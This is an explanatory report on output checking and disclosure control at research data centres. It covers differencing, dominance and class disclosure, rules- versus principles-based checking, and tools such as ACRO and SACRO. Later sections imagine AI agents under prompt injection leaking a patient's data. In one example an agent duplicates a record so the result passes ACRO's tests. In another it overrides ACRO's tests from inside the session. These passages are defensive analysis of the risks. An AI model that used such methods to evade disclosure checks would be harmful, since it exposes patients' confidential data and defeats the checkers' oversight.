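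Dominance also affects averages, because a reader who knows the number of firms can turn an average back into a total. It can even affect a safe statistic such as the Herfindahl index, which measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. For the four firms, the index is 0.9² + 0.06² + 0.025² + 0.015², or about 0.814. Its square root is 90.2%, almost exactly the largest firm's 90% share. The guide therefore suggests releasing the index only if it is below a limit such as 0.81.

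A checker can't see dominance in the finished table, because the total would also be £1,000 million if each firm had a turnover of £250 million. According to Green and colleagues, researchers often ignore the dominance rules even though they are easy to calculate.

Ritchie doubts that this does much harm. The second firm would have to know that it is second and have a good idea of what the smaller firms contribute. Even in an industry with two very large firms, he expects them to know more about each other than they could learn from a total. He advises checkers without the necessary figures to worry only if the group is easy to identify, its largest members are famous or obvious, and each of those is as large as all the smaller ones combined. A regional table of factories can easily meet these conditions, but a table of patients' ages will not.

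### Cells of 0% or 100%

If every survey respondent in a group has taken illegal drugs, publishing that result reveals something about each of them, however large the group is. This is called class disclosure, and a minimum count can't prevent it. The test for it is whether any cell is zero or equal to the total of its row or column.

A zero in a table can reveal something about individuals, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like an absence of information. The SACRO guide has a table in which none of the 51 people whose highest qualification came from school is among the top quarter of earners. Anyone who knows that a colleague is one of the 51 can tell that the colleague is not in the top quarter.

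Some zeros are harmless, though. In a British table from 2002, none of the 1,366 workers aged 16 earned less than the minimum wage, because there was no minimum wage at that age. Other zeros are what everyone would expect, such as the number of 16-year-olds with a degree. A count of one would be much riskier than a zero there, because newspapers may well have written about a teenage graduate.

Some centres avoid these judgements by banning zeros. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* bars any output with a count below 10, including zero. But researchers can get round a ban on 0% and 100% without meaning to. In an example from Green and colleagues, a researcher who is not allowed to report that 0% of a group went to college could instead report that 37% left school without qualifications and 63% got school qualifications but nothing higher. This discloses the same thing and is much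 harder to spot.

A table can also disclose information when nearly everyone in a group falls into one cell. Lowthian and Ritchie's guide has a table with six Asian men, one in good health and five in bad health. The man in good health can work out that all the others are in bad health. A test for exactly 0% or 100% would miss this, so some statistical offices extend the test to cells that contain almost everyone or almost no one.

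Maximums and minimums raise the same issue. If the highest income in a village is £45,000, everyone there earns that or less. The checker has to decide whether this reveals anything that wasn't already known. A top wage equivalent to £120,000 a year might reveal something about a group of teachers but hardly anything about senior lawyers.

Class disclosure is also the least convenient risk for researchers. They lose little when a small count is refused, because it is usually poor evidence anyway. But the finding that nobody in a poor former mining area earns more than €20,000 is important for the same reason that it is sensitive.

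### Differencing

An output that passes all of these tests can still reveal a person's data when combined with another output. Suppose a researcher reports that 20 people have a mean income of £31,000, and later reports a mean of £30,000 for 19 of the same people. The first group earns 20 × £31,000 = £620,000 in total and the second earns 19 × £30,000 = £570,000, so the twentieth person must earn the difference, £50,000.

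For any mean of n people and another that leaves one of them out, the missing value is:

n × (mean of all n) − (n − 1) × (mean of the others)

This is differencing: comparing two similar outputs to work out the values of the few records by which they differ. Both groups easily pass a threshold of ten. Researchers can produce such a pair innocently, for example by dropping an unusually high earner and recalculating, which exposes the income of that outlier.

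Rounding gives limited protection. If the researcher had rounded both means to the nearest £100, each could be wrong by up to £50. Multiplying each error by the number of people in that mean gives a combined error of at most £1,950, so the reader would still know that the twentieth person earned between £48,050 and £51,950. Rounding to the nearest £1,000 would widen the range to between £30,500 and £69,500.

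Counts are just as vulnerable. If one table shows 12 rural residents aged 50 to 54 and another shows 11 homeowners among them, exactly one of the 12 does not own a home.

Subtraction can also recover a number that the checker has removed. Suppose a table divides 40 people by education, and the checker removes the count of people with degrees because it is four, below the threshold of five. The researcher changes the total to 36 to match. But another table divides the same people into 26 urban and 14 rural residents, so a reader can add those to get 40, then subtract 36 to get the missing four.

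A higher threshold may make this worse. In this example, a threshold of three would have left the four visible, with nothing to recover, and a threshold of 15 would have hidden the 14 rural residents as well. Ritchie tested the problem on a real dataset of 686 charity records divided into five years. Readers could not recover any hidden counts with a threshold of up to six, but with a threshold of ten they could do so in four of the five years. None of the recovered counts was as low as one or two, however, and in his simulations higher thresholds reduced the exposure of ones and twos.

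### Why differencing has no complete solution

For any table, someone could design a second one that differs from it by a single person. To prove that a table is safe, a checker would have to compare it with every past and future release from the same data. A paper that someone else publishes later may make a harmless output disclosive.

Even the past is too large to check completely. With an archive of N outputs, comparing a new output with each of them takes N checks. But the new output might also reveal something in combination with two earlier ones, and the number of pairs is:

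N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

With 10,000 archived outputs, there are about 50 million pairs for each new output, and more than 166 billion groups of three. The number of pairs roughly quadruples whenever the archive doubles, so an archive of 100,000 outputs would have about 5 billion.

A program that made these comparisons would also need information about what the variables mean. Green and colleagues give the example of two tables from one survey, in which the highest salary is €25,000 among people aged 18 to 23 and €35,000 among those aged 18 to 24. A person can see that somebody aged 24 earns €35,000, but a program would need the information that the second group contains the first. If the tables came from surveys several months apart, this would no longer be certain, because people would have had birthdays in between.

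In practice, offices decide which earlier outputs are reasonable to check, such as recent ones by the same researcher. Ritchie distinguishes two policies. Under strong differencing, an office tries to leave no reasonable chance that anyone could subtract one published table from another. This can work for official statistics, because the office plans its tables in advance. Under weak differencing, a centre accepts some risk and weighs it against the value of the results it would otherwise refuse. Most research data centres do this, whatever their official policy is.

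There is little evidence about how often differencing exposes anyone in research. Ritchie writes in the SACRO guide that differencing is likely to be a problem only within a single project. Researchers clean the data and choose their samples in their own ways, often without explaining them clearly, and others frequently cannot reproduce their results even from the same dataset. So if one researcher reports on 20 people and another on 19, nobody can be sure that the groups differ by only one person.

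This accidental protection would probably be weaker with an AI agent. An agent can keep a script and rerun it with one condition changed, so that two results differ only by the people who meet that condition. The hospital's agent might tell one user the average length of stay on a ward and tell another the average for patients under 90. If the ward has only one patient aged 90 or over, the two users can work out together how long that patient stayed. This could happen without either user intending harm, and a malicious user could ask both questions. Checking each answer separately would not be enough to prevent this, but the agent's operator could limit the questions or add noise to the answers, as differential privacy does.

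### What the output leaves out

Apart from spotting some obvious small counts and zeros, a checker can't complete any of these tests from the output alone. To test for dominance, they need to know the largest individual contributions. For a mean or a regression, they need to know how many people it is based on, and for a business table, whether several sites belong to one owner. To check for differencing, they need the earlier outputs and the exact rules used to include or exclude people from the sample.

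The researcher can supply most of this, and the software that produced the statistic can calculate the counts and shares at the same time. An honest researcher has no reason to falsify them. If the analyst is an agent, it would be better for a separate program to calculate them from the records.

A checker also needs knowledge that is not in the records. They need to know something about wages to recognise that a minimum is unsurprising, and something about an industry to realise that everybody could name its largest firm.

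### Possible and actual disclosure

All these tests check for possible disclosure. Disclosure actually occurs only if a reader can work out which person a number describes and learns something new as a result. A cell with one person in it may reveal nothing if nobody can tell who that person is.

Lowthian and Ritchie illustrate the difference with an imaginary John Smith, who tells his local paper that he was one of the black men in a survey. A table from the survey shows five black men, all in fair health. The same table may or may not reveal Smith's health, depending on how the five were selected. If the survey included only five black men, readers now know his health. If it included 15 and the table covers those in their twenties, anyone who can guess his age probably knows it too. But if the five are the men whose answers about income the researcher considered usable, readers will probably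 not be able to tell whether Smith is one of them. If they are the men who have recently been in hospital, it may depend on whether a neighbour saw the ambulance.

No formula can determine whether an output would disclose confidential information, because that depends on what readers already know. Ritchie recommends assuming that the output is harmless, then looking for a plausible chain of events that would lead to disclosure. If a checker instead required proof that there was no risk, there would always be another scenario to rule out. Ritchie applies his approach to a graph of British wages from 2002 in which one 19-year-old appears to earn about £70 an hour. This might be an actor or a footballer, but he thinks it very unlikely that anyone would discover who it was, so he would release the graph.

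Centres nevertheless start with tests for possible disclosure, partly because these place little burden on researchers and partly because centres want to avoid the appearance of a breach. Ritchie imagines a street poll in Cardiff in which only one person who does not speak Welsh supports independence. Somebody may decide that they know this person, and even a wrong guess could cause a complaint.

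A possible disclosure may be much more likely to become an actual one with a hospital's AI agent than with an economics paper, whose readers seldom know who was in the sample. A receptionist who asks the agent about last week's patients on one ward may know all their names but have no right to see their diagnoses. If the agent answers that they all tested positive for the same infection, the receptionist learns a confidential fact about each patient, however many there were.

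## Fixed rules or trained judgement

Disclosure tests can flag harmless outputs, and an output that reveals something about a person can pass all of them. Research data centres have two ways of dealing with these errors.

In rules-based checking, an output may leave the data centre only if it meets fixed rules, and nobody can make an exception. If no rule covers a new kind of statistic, it can't be released until someone writes one. In principles-based checking, the same rules are only guidelines, and the checker may release an output that fails them or withhold one that passes.

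In his 2011 paper, Ritchie drafted an example of a threshold for principles-based checking. Table cells that contain at least five people or firms are normally acceptable, but this is a rule of thumb, and anyone who wants to depart from it has to justify doing so. A researcher can get a smaller count released by showing that it would not breach confidentiality. The checker can insist on a larger count if the values in a cell hardly vary, or if readers could link the data to a few firms.

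### One table under both approaches

*Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* (Alves and Ritchie, 2020), a paper on running output checks efficiently, includes a fictional table of diabetes and a genetic marker.

| | Has the marker | Does not have the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Men diagnosed with diabetes | 18 | 2 |
| Men with no diagnosis | 72 | 684 |
| Women diagnosed with diabetes | 21 | 5 |
| Women with no diagnosis | 64 | 502 |

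Suppose a researcher submits this table to a rules-based centre with a threshold of three. The count of two fails, so the checker refuses the table, whatever reasons the researcher gives. She can combine men and women, which raises the smallest count to seven. The new table passes, but it no longer shows whether the marker matters equally for both sexes.

She could also report percentages instead of counts, stating that 90% of the 20 diagnosed men have the marker. The smallest group in that table has 20 people, so the table passes too, unless the centre has a separate rule about percentages. But anyone can work out that two of the men do not have the marker, which is the count the centre refused to release.

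A principles-based centre would probably start from a higher threshold, such as ten. The counts of two and five would both fail, and so would the seven in the combined table, so the checker would refuse either version by default. But the researcher can make an exception request, arguing for the release of an output that breaks a rule of thumb. She might point out that nobody could identify either of the two men without already knowing that he has diabetes and lacks the marker, and that the table contains nothing else about him. The checker might accept this after making sure that no other table in her paper gives, say, the average income of the same two men.

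The checker can also be stricter than the rule of thumb. Alves and Ritchie suggest that a checker might ask for a higher threshold for this table if the data are particularly sensitive and the patients are easy to identify. For example, if the patients all attended one small clinic, the checker might refuse the table even if every count is above ten.

### When a checker may make an exception

A checker can make an exception to a rule of thumb only if the output is harmless and important to the researcher's work, and the researcher rarely asks for exceptions. Otherwise, the checker treats the rule of thumb as a fixed rule.

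The last two conditions are there to limit the time the checker spends on arguments, not to protect confidentiality. A researcher who wants a small count only because it was in the original table should drop it, even if releasing it would harm nobody. Alves and Ritchie leave "important" and "rare" undefined and let the researcher decide what is important. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a more recent guide for centres, gives the checker the final say on both.

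A checker may also refuse a harmless output, even with time to spare, because checking it would be a poor use of that time. Ritchie describes a researcher who asked the UK statistics office to clear a log file of 300,000 lines. The staff considered the request and refused it. In 2007, the volume of output was their main reason for refusing requests.

This power gives researchers a reason to think before they submit. Someone whose table breaks a rule of thumb can submit it anyway and hope it passes, leave it out, or talk to the checker first. Checkers tolerate the occasional table that breaks a rule, but a researcher who often submits them may wait longer for later requests. Researchers often leave the table out because they produce far more results than they need. Talking to the checker can lead to a solution that neither side had considered, such as checking the program instead of its results.

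### Why exceptions allow a stricter threshold

The main argument for judgement is that a rules-based centre has to use a single threshold both to protect confidentiality and to let useful results out. A low threshold makes the centre more likely to release a count that identifies somebody, while a high one blocks findings that would have harmed nobody. Nobody can correct the outcome afterwards, so the centre has to compromise.

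Ritchie measured both effects when he investigated the popularity of ten as a threshold. He simulated pairs of overlapping tables, such as one of all residents and one of homeowners only. He recorded how often a reader could subtract one table from the other to find a count of one or two, and how often the threshold removed any cells from the original tables.

| People in the dataset | Threshold | Simulations that exposed no count of one or two | Simulations that lost no cells |
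|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 5% | 49% |
| 500 | 10 | 33% | 4% |
| 500 | 30 | 52% | None |
| 5,000 | 3 | 65% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 65% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 30 | 78% | 67% |

With 500 people, raising the threshold improved protection but removed a great many results. At a threshold of 30, no simulation kept more than half of its cells. With 5,000 people, raising the threshold from three to ten made almost no difference to either protection or usefulness. The trade-off between the two therefore mostly affects small datasets and, presumably, small groups within large ones. Ritchie found no threshold that was best overall.

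If researchers can ask for exceptions, the threshold doesn't have to let every useful result through. The centre can set it high enough to remove nearly all the risk, then individually consider the few important results it blocks. This lets most British centres with principles-based checking require counts of at least ten, as Lowthian and Ritchie explain. Researchers accept this because they mainly want regressions and mostly use tables to describe large groups. The high threshold also helps checkers, who can quickly approve a table in which every count is well above the danger level.

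Advocates conclude that principles-based checking is both safer and more useful. That conclusion depends on checkers granting exceptions wisely, since a high threshold gives no protection when the checker waives it, and researchers ask for waivers precisely when counts are small. Requests must also be rare, because if researchers asked for an exception for every table, the high threshold would only create more work.

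Some rules-based organisations reply that they could get the same flexibility by writing better rules, but such rules are hard to write. The threshold rule that Ritchie kept amending grew from 17 words to 47, by Alves and Ritchie's count. A rule that lets through only the harmless zeros would be just as hard to write. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) gives the example of the number of people with cancer of an organ they were born without.

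### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules let researchers know in advance what will pass. They also keep decisions consistent across years, datasets and teams. *Quantitative Data* gives this consistency as the reason fixed rules appeal to producers of official statistics. When an office publishes the same table every year, the table's contents should not depend on who checked it.

Rules are also easier to explain to the organisations that supply the data, which often know only the checks used for official tables. Alves and Ritchie accept this advantage, although they think the reassurance it gives suppliers is misplaced. Staff can apply a clear rule without knowing much about statistics, and researchers can learn it from a handout.

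Nobody can talk a checker into an exception if the checker has no power to make one. Ritchie himself worried that researchers might browbeat a poorly prepared team into accepting lower and lower standards. He proposed that the team always have the final decision and that somebody independent review its rules from time to time.

The Northern Irish health data service HBS works in much this way. It tells researchers to follow its general rules "at all times", and returns any output that breaks them or is hard to understand, which the researcher must correct and resubmit. In 2017, the Northern Ireland centre in Lowthian and Ritchie's network also used fixed rules, and researchers could not challenge its decisions. Its staff still took the same disclosure training as their colleagues elsewhere.

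Fixed rules also suit automated checking. Statistics Norway's online system, microdata.no, makes every decision automatically and produces only outputs that it has a rule for. Its initial threshold for tables was 1,000 observations, yet Alves and Ritchie report that users responded very positively, partly because they saw each decision immediately. This counts against the argument that researchers will accept a strict threshold only if they can ask for exceptions. But Statistics Norway also runs a full research data centre, so users who need more detail have another option.

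### The Virtual Microdata Laboratory

Critics of principles-based checking say it leaves researchers uncertain, produces inconsistent decisions and costs too much. Its advocates reply mainly with evidence from the Virtual Microdata Laboratory at the UK statistics office, where they developed the method.

They report that the Laboratory handled 2,500 requests a year at its peak, or about ten every working day. One member of staff did each day's checking and generally met a target of no more than half an hour. A typical request contained several regressions and a couple of descriptive tables, or a log file, and one contained more than fifty graphs. Half an hour for ten requests is three minutes each. That is plausible if the checker could approve most results at a glance, but it would have left little time to compare new tables with old ones.

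The Laboratory was also quick. Ritchie writes that in 2007 it returned 90% of results within one business day. In 2003, its target had been two weeks.

The developers accept that researchers could not always predict a decision, but say the process and criteria were clear. They believed the Laboratory refused about 5% of requests, though they had no figures. The Laboratory trained more than 800 researchers in seven years and asked fewer than five to repeat the training.

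About twenty people worked as checkers over the same period. Periodic reviews found slight differences between them but no practical effect on outcomes. Some researchers thought one checker was more lenient than the others, although the developers say that even this person's approvals were well within the safety margin. Five checkers, including this one, once saw the same researcher's output and independently reached the same opinion.

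This is encouraging, but it comes from the people who invented the method, and some of it is from memory. The figures for refusals are especially uncertain. In 2007, Ritchie put refusals at roughly one paper a month, whereas 5% of 2,500 requests would be about ten a month. The two estimates may be compatible, because one paper could involve several requests and the Laboratory became busier later. Five checkers agreeing about one output is an anecdote, and the developers judged what counted as a safe margin. None of these figures show how many harmful outputs the checkers missed.

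The evidence on cost is also weak. Alves and Ritchie say that between 2008 and 2010 the Laboratory reportedly released more outputs than comparable European centres at a much lower staff cost, but their sources are conversations and presentations. They find no solid evidence that principles-based checking costs more, but they also say the approaches are difficult to compare, so there is little solid evidence that it costs less.

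Training is the main initial expense, but the Laboratory's developers describe a centre whose clearance rates and quality suffered immediately when it did not train new staff. Alves and Ritchie concede that a centre with few requests may spend least by using simple rules, allowing occasional exceptions and letting checkers learn on the job.

### Evidence from larger and newer services

The Laboratory's successor, the Secure Research Service, is much larger. It had over 6,000 accredited researchers in 2025, about 1,900 of them active, according to *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), a report by ADR UK, a partnership that funds research on public records.

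Clearance has also been much slower. In *Service updates*, an undated bulletin, the ONS asked researchers to allow at least 10 working days for outputs and some other requests. It said that recent clearances had averaged closer to 15 working days because of continuing high demand. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024) reports that the ONS introduced a single level of clearance in June 2024 to speed up the process.

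The wait also depends on the number of checkers and the complexity of the requests, so a long queue does not prove that judgement is slow. Fixed rules applied by the same number of people might also have produced a queue. But Ritchie described the Laboratory's system as low-cost and scalable, and it did not maintain its one-day turnaround as the service grew.

OpenSAFELY, the British health data platform, is a more independent example of how to make decisions consistent. Two checkers review each request and mark every file as approved, approved subject to a change, or rejected. A file is released only when both have approved it, according to *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) by the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group behind the platform. The institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023) describes the assessment that checkers must pass before they start,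 which includes a set of sample requests and an essay-style question.

A second checker makes it less likely that one lenient colleague will release something harmful. It does not reduce excessive caution and may increase it, because the stricter of the two prevails. A checker risks a scandal by releasing a harmful table but only annoys a researcher by refusing a harmless one. Green and colleagues warn in their 2024 guide that checkers may have an incentive to overprotect, and that managers will find this hard to monitor.

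Centres can also differ from one another. HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs*, a specification for British health data centres, notes that they share no established standard for output checking. A researcher working at two centres may therefore get different answers about the same table, even if each centre is consistent.

### Which centres use which approach

A 2016 survey of 12 centres in Europe, North America and Oceania found an even split between the approaches. By 2020, most European centres said they were principles-based, and Green and colleagues named France as an exception. The 2024 guide says that most British centres now use principles-based checking. Official statistics still generally follow fixed rules.

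But these labels are not very reliable. Alves and Ritchie say that almost no rules-based organisation follows its rules without exception. Most let researchers argue informally for an output that breaks the rules, which Alves and Ritchie call "ad hoc" checking. Some centres also ignore rules that do not suit them, most often the rules on dominance.

Ad hoc checking is a compromise with problems of its own. If a centre has no official policy on exceptions, it may treat researchers unequally without anyone being able to say why. Any request may turn into a negotiation, so every checker needs skills that are unnecessary under the official policy. Informal exceptions also usually make checking more lenient, because checkers can release an output that breaks a rule but have no clear authority to stop a harmful one that follows the rules.

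A principles-based centre can come close to fixed rules by granting very few exceptions, and the 2024 guide advises teams with minimal resources to do this. It still differs from an ad hoc centre because it tells everybody how to ask for an exception, as the Department for Education does for English education records.

### What judgement depends on

Principles-based checking assumes that researchers are honest, including when they ask for exceptions. It also depends on several features of the relationship between researchers and checkers:

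- Both sides need training. In Lowthian and Ritchie's network, checkers took the same course as researchers and had extra training in difficult conversations. The Dutch centre asks researchers a question about security or disclosure when they log in, and a wrong answer delays them.
- Researchers need to care about their reputation with the checkers. The Virtual Microdata Laboratory cleared the easiest outputs first and told researchers so, which gave them a reason to become known for tidy work. Its developers opposed lighter checks for senior academics, because experienced people still make mistakes and junior staff often adopt safe habits more readily.
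- They also need to deal with each other repeatedly. A checker can tell that a request is rare only by knowing about earlier ones, and a researcher who will need another result next month has good reason not to waste the checker's time today.
- The centre needs sanctions. It can make a difficult researcher wait longer, require more training, or refuse access until the researcher complies. The 2024 guide recommends moving through these steps very quickly if someone is uncooperative.
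- The researcher has to know what each result is worth. A checker cannot tell which of forty tables a paper really needs. The researcher can, and because it takes effort to argue for an exception, she will normally do so for only one or two of them, whereas an AI agent could argue for all forty in seconds.

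## Sorting the queue and automating the routine checks

An agent that argues for an exception for every table turns easy decisions into hard ones. A checker can refuse a table with a low count in seconds. If someone requests an exception, the checker has to read the argument, look at the data and think about who might recognise the people in the table. Alves and Ritchie suggest that centres sort requests by the kind of work they need, so staff can spend their time on the difficult ones.

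### Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens

They borrow four categories from operations management, where engineers first used some of them to plan factory work, and explain them by comparison with a bank.

| Type | Share of requests | At a bank | At a data centre | Who or what should handle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 80–90% | Checking a balance | A small table with large counts, a regression with enough observations | Software, or staff who can recognise the type of output and follow rules |
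| Repeater | 10–20% | Opening an account in person | A graph, a set of linked tables, a table with an exception request | Staff who know the data and understand disclosure in practice |
| Stranger | 1–2% | Opening an account with an unfamiliar official document | A statistic the centre has never released before | A skilled statistician, who also writes a guideline for next time |
| Alien | No estimate | Opening an account for a pet | A linked dataset the researcher wants to take away, a video | Someone who can decide what the centre is for |

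The shares come from Alves and Ritchie's personal experience, not from a count.

A type of output should be a stranger only once. The first time a researcher submits a heat map, a statistician decides whether to release it and how to treat heat maps in future. Alves and Ritchie would classify heat maps as runners and box plots as repeaters. An alien raises a question about the centre's purpose that statistical skill doesn't answer. For example, if several researchers want to link datasets, the centre might build a separate area for that work.

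A table with a count below the threshold is a runner, and is rejected, unless the researcher requests an exception, which makes it a repeater. Runners are processed faster, so researchers have a reason to fix a table instead of arguing about it. Waiting doesn't deter an agent, so its operator may have to limit the number of exceptions it can request.

Most repeaters are probably not exception requests. In workshops for SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), staff from British centres said exceptions came up most weeks or every few weeks. At a centre with ten requests a day, that is well below 10% of requests, so graphs and complicated tables must make up most of the other repeaters.

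When Alves and Ritchie wrote, staff still checked runners by hand because that was faster than using software, even though runners seem an obvious thing to automate. The existing programs came from official statistics and needed a technical description of each table before they could test it. Writing that description is worthwhile for a table that an office publishes every year, but not for one that a researcher makes once.

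### Checking everything, newcomers, a sample or nobody

A centre can also save time by checking fewer outputs. Green and colleagues found in 2020 that some centres checked everything and some checked nothing, while Denmark checked all of newcomers' work and a sample of the rest. Alves and Ritchie add that some centres let trusted researchers check and release their own outputs.

Sampling is good at finding habits and poor at finding single mistakes. If a centre checks 10% of outputs, a researcher's one harmful table has a 90% chance of leaving unseen. If the researcher makes the same mistake in 20 tables, the chance that a checker sees at least one of them is:

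1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

By then most of the 20 tables have left the centre, but it can still retrain the researcher and look for the others. Checking newcomers is similar. It catches the mistakes people make before they have learned the rules, and relies on them to keep following the rules afterwards. A centre that checks nobody saves the most time, but may hear about a mistake only from someone outside.

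Sampling would detect an agent's bad habits fairly well. Thousands of copies of one model are likely to share a habit, such as printing a few example records at the end of a report, so a modest sample would reveal it. Sampling would work badly against a planted instruction, which may affect only one output. An agent's good record also means less than a researcher's, because it may not predict how the agent behaves after a model update or how it responds to a planted instruction it has not yet read. An operator could reasonably treat each new version like a new researcher, but would have no good reason to stop checking it after a few months.

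### Systems that decide for themselves

Statistics Norway's microdata.no shows how far automation can go. Every output is a "runner", a routine type that the system has a rule for. A request that no rule covers is an "alien", and staff may write a new rule for it.

The other service, LISSY, lets researchers send in code to analyse international data on income and wealth. Its server applies simple, strict rules, but they can be less strict than the Norwegian system's because the server can also set a job aside for a person to review. Users find out immediately whether their code may run, and the service encourages them to rewrite it instead of waiting for a review. LISSY handled 73,000 jobs in 2018, or 200 a day, with a small staff.

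Both services control what users can ask for. A research data centre that lets people write almost any code has a harder problem, because its software must work with whatever they produce.

### How ACRO and SACRO work

ACRO, a free software package, tests results as a researcher produces them. It grew out of a prototype that Eurostat funded. SACRO (semi-automated checking of research outputs) is the larger toolkit that adds a viewer for the human checker. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* describes how version 0.4.7 works.

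Before anyone uses ACRO, the centre writes its limits into a settings file. The defaults are a threshold of ten for table cells, a minimum of ten residual degrees of freedom, a limit of 90% for the N,K rule (where N is 2) and a limit of 10% for the p% rule. ACRO also treats zeros as disclosive unless the centre changes that setting.

Suppose the economist with the factory data worked at a centre that used ACRO. She would explore the data in Stata as usual. When she was happy with a table, she would rerun the command with "acro" in front of it. Python and R users make a similarly small change. ACRO is called a wrapper because it takes the user's command, runs the tests, and passes the command on to the ordinary software. Germany's Bundesbank has tools that do similar tests, but its researchers have to learn new commands for them.

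The economist would see her table and a second table of the same shape, with "ok" or the name of a failed test in each cell. In a demonstration table of average grant income by year and grant type, seven of the 24 cells fail. Six have too few contributors, and one of those six also fails both dominance tests. The seventh has enough contributors, but the largest is too dominant.

ACRO then marks the whole output as a pass, a fail or in need of review. Tables with negative values go to review, for example, because the dominance tests are inconclusive for them. A pass means only that the output got through the minimum checks that staff would otherwise have done by hand.

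She can now change the table, delete it, let ACRO blank out the failing cells, or keep it and request an exception. If she has used a method that ACRO doesn't support, she can still add the file, and the checker will see that no automatic test has covered it.

When she finishes, she runs the "finalise" command. ACRO then prompts her for a reason to release any failed output that she has not already justified. It accepts any text, and the reason given in the demonstration is "Trust me, I'm a professor!" Finally, ACRO saves the outputs in a folder, with a report of every test and a digital fingerprint of each file that would show if somebody altered it later.

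The checker opens the folder in the viewer, which the OpenSAFELY team built. The viewer lists the files, colours failing cells red, and shows which test a cell failed when the checker hovers over it. It also shows the economist's comments, her exception requests and the relevant code. The checker approves or rejects each output, sometimes against ACRO's recommendation, and the viewer packages only the approved ones for release.

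ACRO leaves several risks to the checker. Version 0.4.7 does not compare tables, so it can't detect when differencing would recover a number, even one that ACRO has blanked out. Its support for graphs is limited. For regressions, it tests the degrees of freedom but not the number of people in each category. For example, a saturated model of 500 people's hourly pay with four coefficients has 496 degrees of freedom, so it would pass even if it revealed the exact pay of the only part-time man.

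### Trials and the consensus statement

Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish centre, tried the toolkit on past projects, using researchers' real code and files they had asked to release. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the project's final report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes the centre's verdict that the tool "met the accuracy of a human output checker".

That is encouraging, but the report does not give the number of outputs or the mistakes made by the human checkers and the software. The checkers' decisions were also the benchmark, so the trial could not easily show whether people and software had missed the same things. The files came from approved researchers, and the trial did not test whether the software could withstand someone trying to fool it.

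SACRO was harder to install than to use. Grampian restricted Python in its main environment, so staff had to run the software in a separate one. They also wanted it to cover more of the methods available in R. Smith and colleagues expected most British centres to have SACRO available by the end of 2025. DARE UK's undated update, *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)*, says four further projects were due to report on how well it works in practice.

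The project also produced the consensus statement, which sets out principles for automating output checks. By the end of October 2023, its signatories included ONS, Public Health Scotland, HDR UK and ICPSR, an American data archive. They agreed that every output from confidential data should be checked in some way before it leaves an organisation, which is stricter than the practice at the centres that check nobody's outputs. They also wanted centres to test automated systems thoroughly before adopting them, and to record the errors that people and machines make.

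Under the process in the statement, software grades each output green, amber or red, and at least one person still checks every output, including the green ones. A centre that now uses two checkers per output could drop to one, which would halve the number of human checks, and the grades should make the remaining checks quicker. But the checkers' work would still grow in proportion to the number of outputs.

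Members of the public who took part in the project wanted training to make sure that checkers still concentrate when the report is green. This will be hard if nearly every report is green and checkers rarely find anything wrong.

### Testing during the analysis or at the end

ACRO runs during the analysis because the records are then in the computer's memory, so it can easily count the people in each cell and find the largest contributor. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* describes testing finished results as considerably harder, since the researcher must supply much more information and find the other outputs to compare. Early tests also let the researcher merge two small groups immediately instead of waiting days for a refusal.

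A check at the end has different advantages. The checker sees exactly which files are about to leave, including any made without ACRO, and can look at them together. The researcher has also finished work by then and has no control over the check.

A check that runs inside a researcher's own session depends on her cooperation, because she controls it. She chooses which commands to run through ACRO and which data to give it. She can also load a settings file with weaker limits, although the checker can see the settings in the viewer. ACRO itself relies on being able to replace a standard Python command with a modified one, and other code in the session could replace ACRO's tests in the same way with ones that always pass.

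An agent can also cheat without altering the tests. Suppose a planted instruction makes a hospital's agent try to release one patient's length of stay. The agent copies the patient's row 20 times and asks ACRO for the average, which is the patient's exact length of stay. ACRO counts 20 contributors, and the two largest supply only 10% of the total, so the average passes the threshold and both dominance tests.

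An honest researcher has no reason to copy a patient's row to raise a count, and a checker who read the code would probably notice it. The operator can't rely on either safeguard with an agent. Rerunning the agent's script in a clean session would prevent the agent from changing the tests, but the script would still copy the row. The tests would therefore also have to count distinct patients in the original records, which the agent must not be able to edit.

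### UK Biobank's planned system

UK Biobank wants software to do most of the checking on a platform where researchers write their own code. In April 2025, a year before it discovered its data for sale, it began consulting suppliers through a notice called *Output Checking System (formerly badged Airlock Software) for Research Analysis Platform*. It published the tender, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner*, in February 2026.

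The plan divides the system into an interface, which manages requests and moves files, and a "Decision Engine", which assesses each file automatically and gives an overall level of confidence. UK Biobank valued the contract for the engine at about £2 million before tax, over three years from July 2026. The system is supposed to prevent both accidental and deliberate release of participants' records and anything else that could identify them. That goal is more ambitious than ACRO's, which is to help people who are trying to follow the rules.

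In the tender, UK Biobank describes manual checking as costly, fallible and "neither desirable nor feasible" for a resource that led to 5,000 publications in a year. Whether it is feasible depends on how long each check takes. If each publication needed ten requests, there would be 50,000 a year. Checking them at three minutes each, roughly the pace of the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, would take 2,500 hours, less than two people's working year. If two checkers each spent half an hour on every request, the work would take 50,000 hours and need about 30 people. Genetic studies could easily need the longer checks, because one file may contain results for millions of genetic variants, too many for anyone to read line by line.

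After the listings appeared, UK Biobank first planned a much simpler control. It would strictly limit file sizes and monitor exports every day, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). A size limit would stop someone from taking all 500,000 records at once, but it would also block large genetic results and would not stop a small file containing one participant's record.

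The chief executive called the coming software "the world's first automated checking system" and expected it around the end of 2026. The Norwegian system was already making every release decision automatically by 2020, but only for results from its own restricted commands. Automatically checking files produced by almost any code would be a bigger achievement.

UK Biobank has since moved the date to early 2027 and will start with a manual system, the method it had called infeasible. That system should arrive later in 2026, with "only limited capacity" to release results, and the automated one should follow. In *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, UK Biobank promises that no data will leave without going through an airlock and that uploads from untrusted sources will face similar controls.

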